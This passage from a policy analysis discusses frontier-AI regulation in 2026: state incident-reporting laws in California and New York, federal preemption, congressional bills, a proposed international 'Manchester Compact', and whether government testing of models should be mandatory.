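Both states can also let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents, as long as it is at least as strict as the state's own. Davis Polk points out that no such standard exists yet. The standard could be a federal guidance document as well as a law. If CAISI published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents and California approved it, a developer could choose to follow the guidance instead of the state's rule. Failing to meet the guidance would then violate California law.

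The federal testing framework can't fill this role now, because it is secret and isn't known to include an incident-reporting standard. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a better example to follow. The two governments tested the same system and published one report, which any other regulator could use. For unreleased models, they could share an unclassified report that identified the version, explained the methods and recorded what the testers could not examine.

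A regulator that accepted foreign evidence would not have to accept the conclusion drawn from it. EU regulators could trust an American finding that Halden's model solved 260 of 400 hacking tasks and still decide that the model's safeguards were too weak for release in Europe.

### Federal preemption of state law

Congress could replace the state laws with one national rule, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, then published a policy framework that asks Congress to override state laws that regulate "AI development". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

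An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. The voluntary testing scheme does little to show such a conflict, because a developer can easily join the scheme and also publish a report in California.

California's and New York's laws are now very similar, though companies complain with some reason about having to follow fifty different laws. A developer could meet both reporting deadlines by reporting to each state within 72 hours. California's Governor, Gavin Newsom, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's amendments suggest that states can align their laws without Congress.

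A single federal law that kept the states' duties and added a common deadline would be simpler. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, Americans would lose the only public reports on frontier models that are legally required and have to rely on promises such as the Accord.

### Bills in Congress and the Manchester Compact

Codifying Trump's order unchanged would leave the differences with Europe and the states in place. The Frontier Act would change more by putting federal oversight under civilian leadership, which might produce results that agencies could share more easily than the NSA's. The Center for American Progress describes that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with dangerous models and with the government's power to restrict them.

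On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that it would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A developer that ignored a duty for a year could owe about $91 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. Unlike a one-off fine, a daily penalty gives a company that is already late a reason to comply sooner.

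Five days later, on the day the companies signed the Accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to require reviews of models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain would be asking others to agree on duties not yet in its own law.

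The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement could reach Chinese developers that no American scheme covers. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations normally aren't binding. Even with a promise to keep humans in control, Halden would not know whom to call after an incident. The compact would be more useful if it contained a common incident form, a shared definition of a serious incident and a rule for passing test results between governments. Countries could agree on these without first agreeing on when to block a model.

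### Whether to make testing mandatory

Supporters of mandatory testing point out that a voluntary scheme depends on the cooperation of the least willing company. The largest American developers have mostly cooperated, but the next company to reach the frontier may have less money, fewer government customers and more reason to rush. California's legislature found that the major developers had begun to publish risk frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

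A statute could also protect developers. A company that knew the test, the time limit and the court of appeal would be in a better position than Anthropic was in June. War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic episode proved the voluntary approach was failing, and calls for a formal review body, which Trump's order avoided. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. According to the law professor Rozenshtein, the company's Dario Amodei would base such decisions on a third-party assessment.

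Opponents can reply that the tests are not ready to carry legal consequences. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a test range that a new model then beat in hours. If Congress had set a legal pass mark based on that range, the mark would have been obsolete almost at once. A company that passed a weak test might also use the result to defend itself in court after an attack.

Staffing would also matter more under a mandatory scheme. A team that reviews one model at a time, for 30 days each, can review 12 a year. The developer of a thirteenth model could release it without a review under a voluntary scheme, but would have to wait under a licensing law, perhaps while a foreign competitor took its customers. War on the Rocks warns that every unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers towards Chinese ones. That is a good argument against open-ended reviews,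 but a review with a fixed time limit would be more predictable than what happened in June.

A licensing law would probably also face a constitutional challenge. Developers could argue that publishing a model, or the code behind it, is speech, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects either. Congress would find it easier to defend a requirement to submit a model for testing than a ban on releasing one without permission.

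Opponents also worry that a new law would give more power to officials who may abuse it. The June export controls make this worry reasonable, but they also weaken it as an argument against legislation. Officials took Anthropic's models offline without any new law, and a statute could limit that power as well as grant it.

The case for requiring access and reporting is therefore stronger than the case for requiring a pass mark. Congress could require the largest developers to submit their models for testing and report incidents. It could let the testing agency update its methods as models improve, and allow a release to go ahead if the agency didn't finish in time. Any power to stop a release would need its own emergency procedure. Smaller developers could start with incident reports, which are little burden unless something goes wrong.
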